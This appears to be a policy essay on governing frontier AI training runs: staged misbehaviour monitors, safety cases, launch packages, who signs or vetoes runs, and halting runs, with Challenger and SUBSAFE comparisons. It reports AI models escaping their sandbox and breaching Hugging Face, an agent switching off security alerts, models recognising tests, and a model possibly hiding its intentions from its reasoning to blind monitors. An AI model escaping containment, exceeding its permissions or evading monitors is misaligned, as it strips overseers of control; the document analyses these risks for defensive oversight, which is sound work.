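OpenAI recommends a live monitoring system with high recall, meaning that it catches a large share of the misbehavior that occurs. High recall usually brings many false alarms. Suppose a run produces 10 million attempts, of which 100 involve serious misbehavior. A monitor that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless attempts will flag 99 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, more than staff could read carefully.

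Developers can solve this by monitoring in stages. If a slower and more expensive monitor reviews the flagged attempts, keeps 98% of the real cases and dismisses 99% of the false alarms, staff receive about 97 real cases and 100 false ones. OpenAI's system works this way. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to reviewer models, which read the reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can then go through the full transcript. Every stage loses some real cases, so the signer needs the whole system's recall as well as the first detector's.

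To measure recall, staff must test the monitors on cases they already know to be bad, either planted or replayed from old incidents. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach. This result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the people who built the monitors knew about the incident. The September escape was a fairer test, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, but a developer learns only about escapes that someone eventually notices.

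The evidence should also show that monitoring covers the run, since even a monitor with perfect recall can't detect problems in a run that isn't connected to it. In August, OpenAI required its new monitoring for RL runs and evaluations with tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Business Today, the monitoring now covers all frontier RL runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of Codex.

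A model with enough access might also interfere with the monitors or the records, even without meaning to hide anything. OpenAI has described an agent that was told by a user not to send Slack messages, applied the instruction to security alerts, and switched them off. OpenAI recommends tamper-proof storage for transcripts, such as write-once accounts, where nobody can change or delete a record. This also protects an investigation from accidental edits by staff.

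### The pretraining case

The model has no tools and takes no actions during pretraining, so most of this evidence does not apply. The signers mainly need to know that the weights are secure, the forecast is sound and the staff are ready.

Some evidence about security can be precise. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each fill 2 terabytes. If the cluster's network caps outbound traffic at 1 megabyte a second, copying them out would take 2 million seconds, or 23 days. With the weights compressed to half a byte each, it would take about 6 days. Staff can show that the cap works by trying to exceed it. The cap would not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so the evidence must also include a list of every copy of the weights and everyone who can physically reach one.

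The signers also need the loss forecast, with its inputs and tolerance band. To check readiness, they can adopt the Department of Energy's practice of watching operators carry out drills. In a drill, a training team could show that it can save a checkpoint, stop the run and lock down the weights within a set time.

The training data and a plan for the next stage are also easy to leave out. Developers may want to remove material that would help a model assist with weapons, and removing it before pretraining is far easier than making the model forget it afterward. The plan for the next stage matters because a company that finishes pretraining before its RL containment is ready will have a strong new model and an idle cluster, and will be tempted to start RL without adequate containment.

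Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to separate cases for pretraining, arguing that splitting the life of a system into separate cases hides how its stages affect one another. Their concern is reasonable, since the choice of pretraining data affects what the RL containment must hold. A developer could address it by keeping a single document, with the pretraining evidence as its first chapter, and requiring the RL team to revise that chapter before adding its own.

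### A launch package for an invented run

Suppose a developer plans to run RL on the trillion-weight base model from the earlier example. The run will start on March 1 and use 10^26 FLOP, which will take about 29 days on the example cluster. The model will attempt 400,000 programming and mathematics tasks, with tools but without internet access. The developer has already done a precursor run on the same tasks.

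| Claim | Evidence | Owner | Expires | Finding that blocks launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks do not reward cheating | Agents reviewed all tasks and staff read 2,000. Staff repaired all 41 exploits found in the precursor run | Head of training data | When anyone adds or edits a task | A known exploit without a repair |
| Graders never see the chain of thought | A search of 10,000 recorded grader inputs found no reasoning text | Head of training software | When anyone changes a grader or the selection of attempts | Reasoning text in any input |
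| The model keeps to its permissions | The precursor model passed the fixed tests, and a two-week audit found no serious violation. It mentioned being tested in 31% of tests, against 14% for the last released model in real use | Head of alignment testing | After 10^25 FLOP, about March 4 | A serious violation, or a gap in test awareness above 20 points |
| The model cannot reach the internet | The strongest available model made 3,000 attempts against each layer. It got through the inner layer twice, and both repairs held when staff repeated the attack | Head of security | March 15, or when anyone changes the network or tools | Any escape past the outer layer, or an unrepaired weakness |
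| Monitors catch serious misbehavior | The full system caught 490 of 500 planted cases and all replayed incidents | Head of monitoring | After 10^25 FLOP, about March 4 | Recall below 95%, or any tool use without monitoring |
| Nobody can alter the records | An administrator tried to delete a transcript and failed | Head of internal audit | March 31 | Any account that can delete a transcript |
| Nobody can copy the weights unnoticed | Staff matched every copy to a list, and the cap on outbound traffic held under test | Head of security | March 31, or when anyone adds storage | A copy that is not on the list |
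| The staff can stop the run | Each shift completed a timed drill | Run manager | When a shift changes its members | A shift without a successful drill |

The numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to justify its own. On the test in OpenAI's study, all six models would have failed the 20-point limit on test awareness, since even the smallest possible gap between their two rates was 33.5 points. A developer that adopted such a limit would have to build more realistic tests before launch, and its managers would feel pressure to raise the limit instead.

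To turn a table like this into a safety case, the developer has to write down how the rows work together. The first three rows reduce the chance that the model will try something harmful. If it tries anyway, the containment should stop it, and if the containment fails, the monitors should alert staff in time to stop the run.

The argument is sound only if one fault cannot defeat several rows at once, and here it probably can. If the model learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning, the count of test awareness would become unreliable and the monitors would lose much of their information. Only the containment would be unaffected, so the signers would want it to be strong enough to hold a model that actively tries to escape, whatever the alignment tests show.

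Expiry dates are useful when plans change. If the RL team adds 30,000 tasks on February 27 that need a new software library, the approval of the tasks lapses at once. The approval of the containment also lapses, because the model would have a new tool. The other approvals remain valid. The team can start on time with the original tasks or wait while staff review the new ones.

If containment stopped an escape attempt during the precursor run, that would support the fourth row and weaken the third. Mowshowitz would like OpenAI to treat an attempt as a misalignment incident even if safeguards stopped it, and a launch package needs the same rule. Otherwise, the package would omit evidence that the model tried to escape whenever containment worked.

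### Writing a case for a conclusion

Critics, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because they are very hard to write adequately or review well. Confirmation bias is part of the problem. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and may stop once they have enough, so the reviewer sees only what they collected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly thinks that the format of safety cases for AI harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

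Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence. In established industries, engineers begin the case when development begins and add evidence about each risk as they go. They argue that Greenblatt's complaint applies to documents that confirm a decision already made. This is a fair defense of the method, but a company can easily misuse the method, especially when it has already reserved the chips.

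Presuming that a system is unsafe does not remove the bias either, if the same managers decide when the evidence is strong enough to overturn that presumption. It helps more to decide before the tests begin which findings would block the launch, just as reactor staff set the tolerance band in advance, and to let people outside the team choose what to attack.

OpenAI has started to do the second with outside assessors. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he sets out the four claims that Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behavior in AI, will assess:

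- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and adversarial attacks do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

These claims are good for a safety case because a single clear counterexample would refute any of the last three. They also cover more than tests on a finished model do, since the first concerns how the developer trained it.

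Apollo's access is limited to a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. The more useful protection for a launch decision is Apollo's planned list of the questions it could not assess, which will show signers what the evidence does not cover.

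It is uncertain whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that such evidence is difficult to produce. Severe accidents are rare, and industries that adopted safety cases also made other changes. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but many of them are paid to write them, which may bias their judgment.

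### Paperwork in place of care

British safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases written only to satisfy a reviewer. They have had decades to observe the problem, since the United Kingdom introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Extensive documentation can make people less careful, as when staff at the Summer reactor relied on a written estimate and stopped watching the instruments.

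David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and criticized the industry in an essay in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks that the race from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and that rules and laws alone will not solve the problem. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's account deserves weight because he wrote the kind of document that a launch gate requires. It suggests that a company can write safety reports for every launch and still move too fast.

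Launch documents should be designed so that staff cannot complete them without doing the safety work. A log of an escape test is better evidence than a paragraph describing the security culture as strong, because a reviewer can use the log to repeat the test. Expiry dates also help, because staff have to keep the file up to date for the authorization to remain valid. The records of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, are useful because each one refers to a particular weld or valve.

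Signers also need time to read the documents. If a developer's managers set a launch date and then allow two days for review, the signers will approve what they have not understood. A developer could set a minimum review period, comparable to DOE's usual three weeks, before it sets the launch date.

### What established practice would add

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without the methods that made it useful. Their main example is that much of the AI literature describes a case that a developer writes when a model is finished. This amounts to arguing that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. In aerospace, they point out, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument.

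OpenAI's September guidelines address some of this criticism because they apply while the model is still learning. But they cover only RL, so they also divide the model's life into separate stages. The reviews that OpenAI described in November cover the later stages too, although reviewing the model at each boundary is not the same as making one argument that covers every stage.

The York researchers also find AI safety cases that put a test result directly beneath a claim with no argument connecting them. In the launch package above, "490 of 500 planted cases" does not by itself support "monitors catch serious misbehavior." Someone must explain why the planted cases resemble what this model would do. If staff copied them from last year's incidents, the figure shows only that the monitors would catch those incidents.

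In conventional safety engineering, developers first search systematically for hazards, then estimate each risk, choose measures to control it and decide what level of risk they will accept. Mowshowitz worries about this kind of enumeration and doubts that even the full OpenAI list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, though he thinks it would be a large improvement. A list covers only the hazards people thought of, and a more capable model may behave in ways they did not foresee.

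Containment partly answers that objection, because a network with no internet connection blocks harmful plans that nobody foresaw. But testers can miss a connection, and a model may affect the people who read its output. OpenAI expects that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next. Its guidelines also include a check that the account of remaining risks is complete. In a launch package, that account could be a page stating what staff did not test, which attacks they lacked the time or the models to try, and why they want to proceed anyway.

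## Who signs, and who can refuse

A launch package restrains a developer only if someone who reads it can refuse the run. The people best able to find faults in the package usually have little power over the launch, and those who do have power mostly learn about the run from summaries. A developer setting up a gate therefore has to decide whose knowledge it needs and whose motives it can trust.

### The possible signers

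| Signer | What they know best | What they gain from a launch | What refusing costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run lead | The tasks, the code and the known faults | A finished model to their credit | Months of their own team's work |
| Head of research | How the run fits the company's plans | Faster progress | Idle chips and a lead for rivals |
| Head of safety | Test results and past misbehavior | Little, apart from the value of their shares | Standing with colleagues, perhaps the job |
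| Security chief | The containment and the copies of the weights | Little, apart from the value of their shares | Friction with every research team |
| Chief executive | Money, competitors and legal exposure | Revenue and a higher valuation | Investors' confidence |
| Board committee | What managers tell it | A more valuable company | Good relations with management |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer lets it see | More work and access | The next contract |
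| Government | Threats that companies cannot see | A stronger national industry | Blame for slowing it |

The run lead knows the most about the run but is the worst choice to approve it, because refusing would mean rejecting their own work. A run lead should write the safety case and answer questions about it. The chief executive, by contrast, may know too little about the run. In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* investigation, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its security chief, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Employees said Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. If so, Altman's signature on a launch would add authority but little knowledge.

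Staff who see a problem cannot always stop the work. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The *Times* saw the messages. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no safeguards in response.

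Competition makes refusal harder for everyone on the list. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says its pause in training hurt it competitively and that it must make such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards.

Share ownership also gives managers a reason to approve a launch. Suppose a research manager holds shares worth $20 million, and the company's value will rise by 5% if the next model arrives on time. The manager then gains $1 million from the launch. A ruinous accident could wipe out the shares, which gives the manager some reason to be careful, but the loss is at most $20 million however many people the accident harms. If the manager puts the chance of such an accident at 1%, the expected loss is $200,000, a fifth of the gain. Safety staff usually own shares too, so requiring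 their signature reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

### How SUBSAFE divides authority

In its submarine safety program, the Navy has three offices answer different questions rather than looking for one unbiased approver. The safety engineer Leveson describes this arrangement in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

The program manager runs a submarine's construction or overhaul and answers for its cost, schedule and quality. The technical authority is a group of engineers, each of whom the Navy has named as responsible for a subject such as welding or hull structure. These engineers set the requirements and decide whether any departure is acceptable. The safety and quality assurance office audits the work and checks that the evidence exists.

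Suppose three weeks before sea trials, a shipyard cannot find the inspection record for a weld on a seawater valve. The program manager cannot waive the record. The technical authority decides which remedies would be safe, perhaps a new ultrasonic inspection, a replacement valve or a depth limit. The program manager then picks one based on cost and time, and the safety office checks that the yard did the work and recorded it.

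Any of the three offices could make a mistake if it acted alone. A program manager under pressure might accept a poor remedy. The engineers might approve a good one that the yard never carried out. Auditors can establish whether the yard followed a requirement, but they aren't the right people to judge whether a departure from it is dangerous. When the offices disagree, the dispute goes to more senior officials and the submarine waits. Dividing the authority also limits the engineers, who can't insist on the most expensive remedy if a cheaper one is acceptable.

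An AI developer could divide responsibility for a launch in the same way. The run lead would choose the design and schedule. Named engineers from outside the run would set the requirements for containment, monitoring and graders, and rule on exceptions. Auditors would check the logs. If the run lead wanted to start before monitoring covered every tool, the engineer responsible for monitoring would decide whether to allow it, and on what conditions.

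### The Challenger launch decision

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters because cold had stiffened the joint's rubber O-ring seals. A presidential commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, investigated both the accident and the decision to launch.

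NASA approved each flight at four levels. Contractors certified their hardware to a NASA center. Morton Thiokol, the booster contractor, certified the boosters to Marshall Space Flight Center, where Lawrence Mulloy ran the booster project under Stanley Reinartz. Marshall then certified them to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program from Houston and reported to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters. All four levels had cleared Challenger by mid-January, before anyone knew how cold the launch would be.

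On the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with Marshall. They expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F at launch after a freezing night. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, and more gas had leaked past the first O-ring on that flight than on any other. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

Mulloy disputed the data and asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to confer privately. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, four managers, including Lund, had reversed the recommendation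 without the agreement of the engineers who had argued against launching.

Marshall asked for the new recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued against launching and, by his own account, declined to sign. Joe Kilminster, a vice president in Utah, signed instead and faxed the page to NASA. McDonald's refusal had no effect because NASA could get a signature from someone else at the company.

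The reversal came from a change in the burden of proof. At a normal readiness review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that this time they had to prove beyond doubt that a launch was unsafe, and Lund told the commission much the same. Nobody had flown an O-ring below 53°F, so Thiokol could not show either that the seal would work at 29°F or that it would fail. Under the usual burden of proof, that uncertainty would have kept the shuttle on the ground, but the launch went ahead.

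The Challenger engineers could have made a stronger case against launching with data they already had. They compared only flights with O-ring damage, and because one of these was at 75°F, temperature seemed not to matter. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. O-rings had shown heat damage on three of the 20 launches at 66°F or warmer and on all four colder launches. A dissenter with a few days to prepare, instead of a few hours, might have noticed this pattern.

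The commission reported in June 1986 that the decision to launch was flawed. Its main findings about the process were these:

- Aldrich and Moore did not know about Thiokol's original written recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition, because Marshall's managers had not told them. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.
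- Marshall tended to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally instead of reporting them upward.
- Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.
- NASA had imposed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-ring problem and then waived it for flight after flight.
- Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

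The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that Marshall's managers mostly followed NASA's rules, and that years of flights with slightly damaged O-rings had led everyone to regard the damage as acceptable. If she is right, extra signers would have helped only if they had not shared that experience. An AI company could come to accept minor escapes from the inner sandbox in the same way if each run produced a few and nothing worse followed.

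Thiokol, which made the boosters for the space shuttle Challenger, in effect had a veto over its launch, since George Hardy of NASA had said he would not overrule the company. The executive in charge of Thiokol's engineering gave up that veto because he also answered to people who wanted the launch. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, claims that requiring several groups to approve would have prevented the launch, because the engineers could advise but had no veto. This is only partly right, given the veto Thiokol already had, though a veto for Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, might have kept the shuttle on the ground.

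After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, NASA created a safety office that reported directly to its administrator. But when Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that safety staff still lacked real independence because they depended on the shuttle program for much of their funding. The investigators recommended an independent technical authority and cited the Navy's SUBSAFE program as an example.

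### OpenAI's rules of September 2026

OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases for training put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, as NASA's normal reviews had. OpenAI's wording is softer than some of the coverage. The company writes that documentation "should be required" and calls its list "initial guidelines," but *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, presents most of the guidelines as things OpenAI must do. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, keeps the "should" and reports that the company has begun to put the recommendations into practice.

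The approval process has these steps:

1. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives its own estimate of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.

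Mowshowitz lists the dissents as "pre-mortems," exercises in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. Writing one before launch gives staff a reason to voice doubts they might not raise in a meeting. It also gives the approvers a document to read, whereas Aldrich and Moore never saw Thiokol's first recommendation.

In 卜's Chinese account, either a teammate or someone from another team could write the dissent. A teammate understands the run but has the same deadline and manager. Someone from another team is freer to criticize but needs longer to learn the details. A developer would do better to choose someone from outside the team and give them enough time and compute to test the weakest claims.

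A dissenter reading the launch package described earlier might object that its planted cases of misbehavior all came from old incidents, and estimate that recall on new kinds was closer to 80% than to the reported 98%. The training team could plant 100 new cases and report the result, argue that the old ones were representative, or accept the risk. The reviewers would then have to decide whether that response was good enough, so they need to see the full dissent rather than the training team's summary of it.

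The vetoes are an improvement over advice that managers can ignore, but OpenAI's reviewers all judge the same safety case, mostly from the same documents, whereas the Navy's three SUBSAFE offices answer different questions. The leaders OpenAI names also do not include the security chief, although much of the case depends on containment. A developer could add the security chief's signature and make each reviewer responsible for a specific part of the case.

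Lack of independence is another weakness. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter commentary by aidatumpoint, describes a reorganization that merged OpenAI's safety and research groups under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. If that structure was still in place in September, the head of safety was vetoing runs that mattered to their own superiors. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the power is not held at one level of management.

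The guidelines also make the senior leaders in charge of a run answerable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and count both in their performance reviews. This gives research managers a personal reason to care about safety. But if the review simply counts incidents, a manager could improve their rating by classifying an escape as a minor fault. A fairer review would measure how quickly the team reported a problem and whether it fixed the cause. The incentive may also be weak compared with that of owning shares. In the example above, a manager with $1 million at stake in the launch might lose a $100,000 bonus for a poor safety review.

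The safety case should be open to internal overseers such as the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Auditors should get enough access to check the claims. The committee could then read the case without having to approve it. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general stated that the committee could require safety measures up to and including halting a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says that safety and security decisions are the narrow area where the nonprofit kept complete control, and argues that the nonprofit is therefore accountable for how OpenAI tested and supervised the models that attacked Hugging Face. If that is right, the committee already has grounds to demand a say in training launches.

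### Policies that mostly govern release

Companies' older safety policies also name approvers, but for different decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such policies. The policies rely on capability thresholds, so most of their requirements apply only once a model has shown, or come close to showing, a dangerous ability.

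| Policy | Who decides | Training | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's guidelines (September 2026) | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Covers frontier RL runs | Not covered |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Company leadership, after advice from its Safety Advisory Group | Covered once a model is Critical, with security requirements from High | Covered |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 version) | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | Restricted if security was inadequate for the model's abilities | Covered |
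| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Corporate governance bodies | Recommends levels of security for the weights | Covered, with some large-scale internal use |

Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The group has no veto, because leadership can approve or reject its recommendation, with oversight from a board committee. The framework's strongest rule on training requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This rule restricts what leadership may approve, but leadership also decides whether a model has reached that level and whether the specified safeguards and controls are adequate.

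According to OpenAI's November account, its process adds safety reviews between stages, and the company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee. The word "may" lets OpenAI decide when either body takes part.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient. They were to share their reasoning with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors and whose members own no shares in the company. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 and loosened its commitment to pause development when safeguards fall short. Every rule in the table is open to this kind of change, because the company that wrote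 a policy can rewrite it and remove a signer's power to refuse.

Google DeepMind's framework assigns approval to bodies inside Google rather than to named people. Once a model has reached a critical capability level, the company reviews a safety case for it before external release. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework does not require a safety case to start a pretraining run.

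### One signature or many

Reactor practice relies on one person's permission, while SUBSAFE relies on several people's agreement. Requiring more approvals can catch more flaws, but it can also block more sound runs. If a careful reviewer had a 60% chance of spotting a serious flaw in a safety case, at least one of three such reviewers working independently would spot it about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). But if each reviewer also wrongly blocked 10% of sound runs, and any one of them could veto a run, together they would block about 27% of sound runs (1 − 0.9³).

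The 94% figure holds only if the three reviewers judge independently. If they all rely on one briefing that omits the flaw, none will catch it. They may also read less carefully because they expect the others to find any problem. If this lowered each reviewer's chance of spotting the flaw from 60% to 25%, the three together would catch it 58% of the time, slightly less often than one reviewer who knew nobody else was checking.

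Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built the Navy's nuclear program, held that responsibility must rest with an identifiable individual. When an accident follows a committee decision, each member can blame the others. A single approver can't do that, but there is also no one else to stop a bad decision if that person is wrong, ambitious or tired.

A developer can have one named person approve a training run and answer for it, while several others can each block it based on a stated part of the evidence, such as containment or monitoring. Dividing the evidence this way reduces duplicated work and the temptation to rely on colleagues. A reviewer's silence should count as refusal, because otherwise someone who has not finished reading will appear to have agreed.

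Three more rules would keep a veto from being dropped overnight, as Lund's was. A reviewer who withdraws a refusal should state in writing which new evidence changed their mind. Managers should not be able to get the signature from someone else. The final approver and the board should see every refusal, including withdrawn ones.

A veto also affects who gets the job. A chief executive who knows that the head of safety can stop a run may prefer an agreeable candidate, but might tolerate a sharp critic in an advisory post. An adviser who finds problems and must persuade others could be better than a signer with a veto who finds none. A developer can guard against the choice of agreeable signers by giving the board a say in appointing and dismissing them. Under European banking law, for example, a bank cannot remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the body that supervises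 its executives.

Dismissal is a concern at AI companies. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. The researchers said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and that they had raised concerns about designs that could make models harder to monitor. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes OpenAI's reply that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out." Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. But anyone OpenAI asks to sign or refuse a run will know about the firings, which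 is a reason to put protections for signers in writing.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators don't depend on the company for promotion or own its shares, so their refusal would carry more weight. But they know less, and the developer controls what they can see. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman each promised to address this by embedding independent evaluators in their companies with access similar to an employee's.

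Anthropic's arrangement is the closer match. It gave staff from the nonprofit METR access to office space, hardware and internal systems. According to the *Journal*, Anthropic told its employees to share information with them, except in categories it considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. The exception is significant because a model's design can affect how well anyone can monitor it.

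OpenAI's first agreements, which it signed in November, are narrower. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. Mowshowitz's account of the agreements explains what each of the four organizations will do:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers.
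- METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest RL run so far. It may set its own priorities within that run, although it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment.
- Transluce, which studies how to test AI systems, will spend about six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use.
- Goodfire, which analyzes the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

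Mowshowitz considers these projects useful but well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, the company limits which employees they can talk to, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, said that before he left he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and that none of his colleagues could explain why they had to after Altman's public promise.

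Neither company has announced that evaluators can block a training run. The published terms cover what evaluators may see and what they may publish. Even full employee-level access would only let them object, as an employee can. Their influence comes mainly from publication. A developer might hesitate to launch if it knew that METR would soon publish a report calling the monitoring inadequate. But a report published months after a run can't stop it, and OpenAI may ask for redactions. After an earlier pilot with OpenAI, METR said the company had redacted some of the findings that it could share.

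A developer could give an outside evaluator a limited power to refuse by making the evaluator's statement a required part of the launch package, without which the run could not start. The evaluator would confirm specific facts, for example that it attacked the containment with the strongest available model, that it saw the complete results, and that no known weakness remained open. This would avoid asking a small nonprofit to decide whether a very expensive run is acceptable overall, which it has neither the mandate nor the information to judge.

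Governments have mostly not sought to sign off on large training runs so far. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers, but it also says that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

An evaluator's independence also depends on who chooses and pays it. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. There is good experimental evidence on auditor independence from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers and the state regulator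 assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut their emissions. A pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model would deceive its developers, but AI developers could copy the payment rule without any new science by contributing to a common fund that assigns evaluators to runs.

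## Holding or stopping a run that has begun

Signers approve or refuse a large run before it begins, but the run lasts for weeks. During a 90-day run, the model keeps changing, engineers alter the software, and testers find flaws that nobody knew about at approval. The approval constrains the run after launch only if it sets conditions for continuing, someone checks them, and the run stops when one fails.

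The stop itself also has to work. In September 2026, a run at OpenAI continued for more than two hours after staff knew that something was wrong with it.

### Saving, halting and rolling back

Engineers can stop a run at almost any moment because the training software saves checkpoints. To resume it, they need the weights, usually two further numbers per weight that track its recent adjustments, and a record of how far the run had got through the training data. For a trillion-weight model that stores each weight and both extra numbers at four bytes apiece, a full checkpoint takes 12 terabytes. A storage system that writes 100 gigabytes a second would save it in two minutes.

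In an orderly halt, the software finishes the current weight update, saves a checkpoint and releases the chips. In an emergency, engineers kill the job immediately, which loses an hour of work on average if the software saves every two hours. An RL run is harder to stop because the model may be partway through thousands of tasks, with programs running in sandboxes. Staff should cut off the model's output and tools first and deal with the weights afterward. They should freeze the sandboxes rather than delete them, because investigators will need the contents.

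To resume a run, engineers load the checkpoint and training continues from there. This is what they want after a hardware failure, but after a safety problem the model keeps whatever it learned before the stop. Suppose a faulty task rewarded cheating from day 10 of a run until staff noticed on day 14. If they repair the task and resume from day 14, the model will still have learned to cheat. They would have to roll back to the checkpoint from day 10 and repeat four days of training.

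Staff can roll back a run only if they kept the old checkpoint and can work out when the trouble began. Daily full checkpoints of a 29-day run would fill about 350 terabytes. Storing them would cost little compared with the chips, but staff would have 29 copies to guard. OpenAI hopes to use the base model of the scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra for new RL runs, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Mowshowitz. That would amount to a rollback to the end of pretraining, discarding what the model learned in RL.

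### What remains after a stop

A reactor's emergency shutdown, or scram, is also quick. Operators or an automatic system release the control rods, which in most pressurized-water reactors fall into the core within a few seconds, and the chain reaction dies away. The reactor still needs cooling because its fission products keep decaying and giving off heat. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, this decay heat is about 200 megawatts just after shutdown and about 13 megawatts a day later. At Fukushima in March 2011, three reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their cores melted after the tsunami disabled the cooling.

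The hazard from a halted training run doesn't fade with time, unlike the decay heat in a shut-down reactor, which falls on a schedule that engineers can calculate. A checkpoint has the same abilities a month later, and a thief who copies it can run it where a stop order can't be enforced. Other teams inside the company may also keep using the model, because halting the training job doesn't affect copies they have already loaded for tests or internal work.

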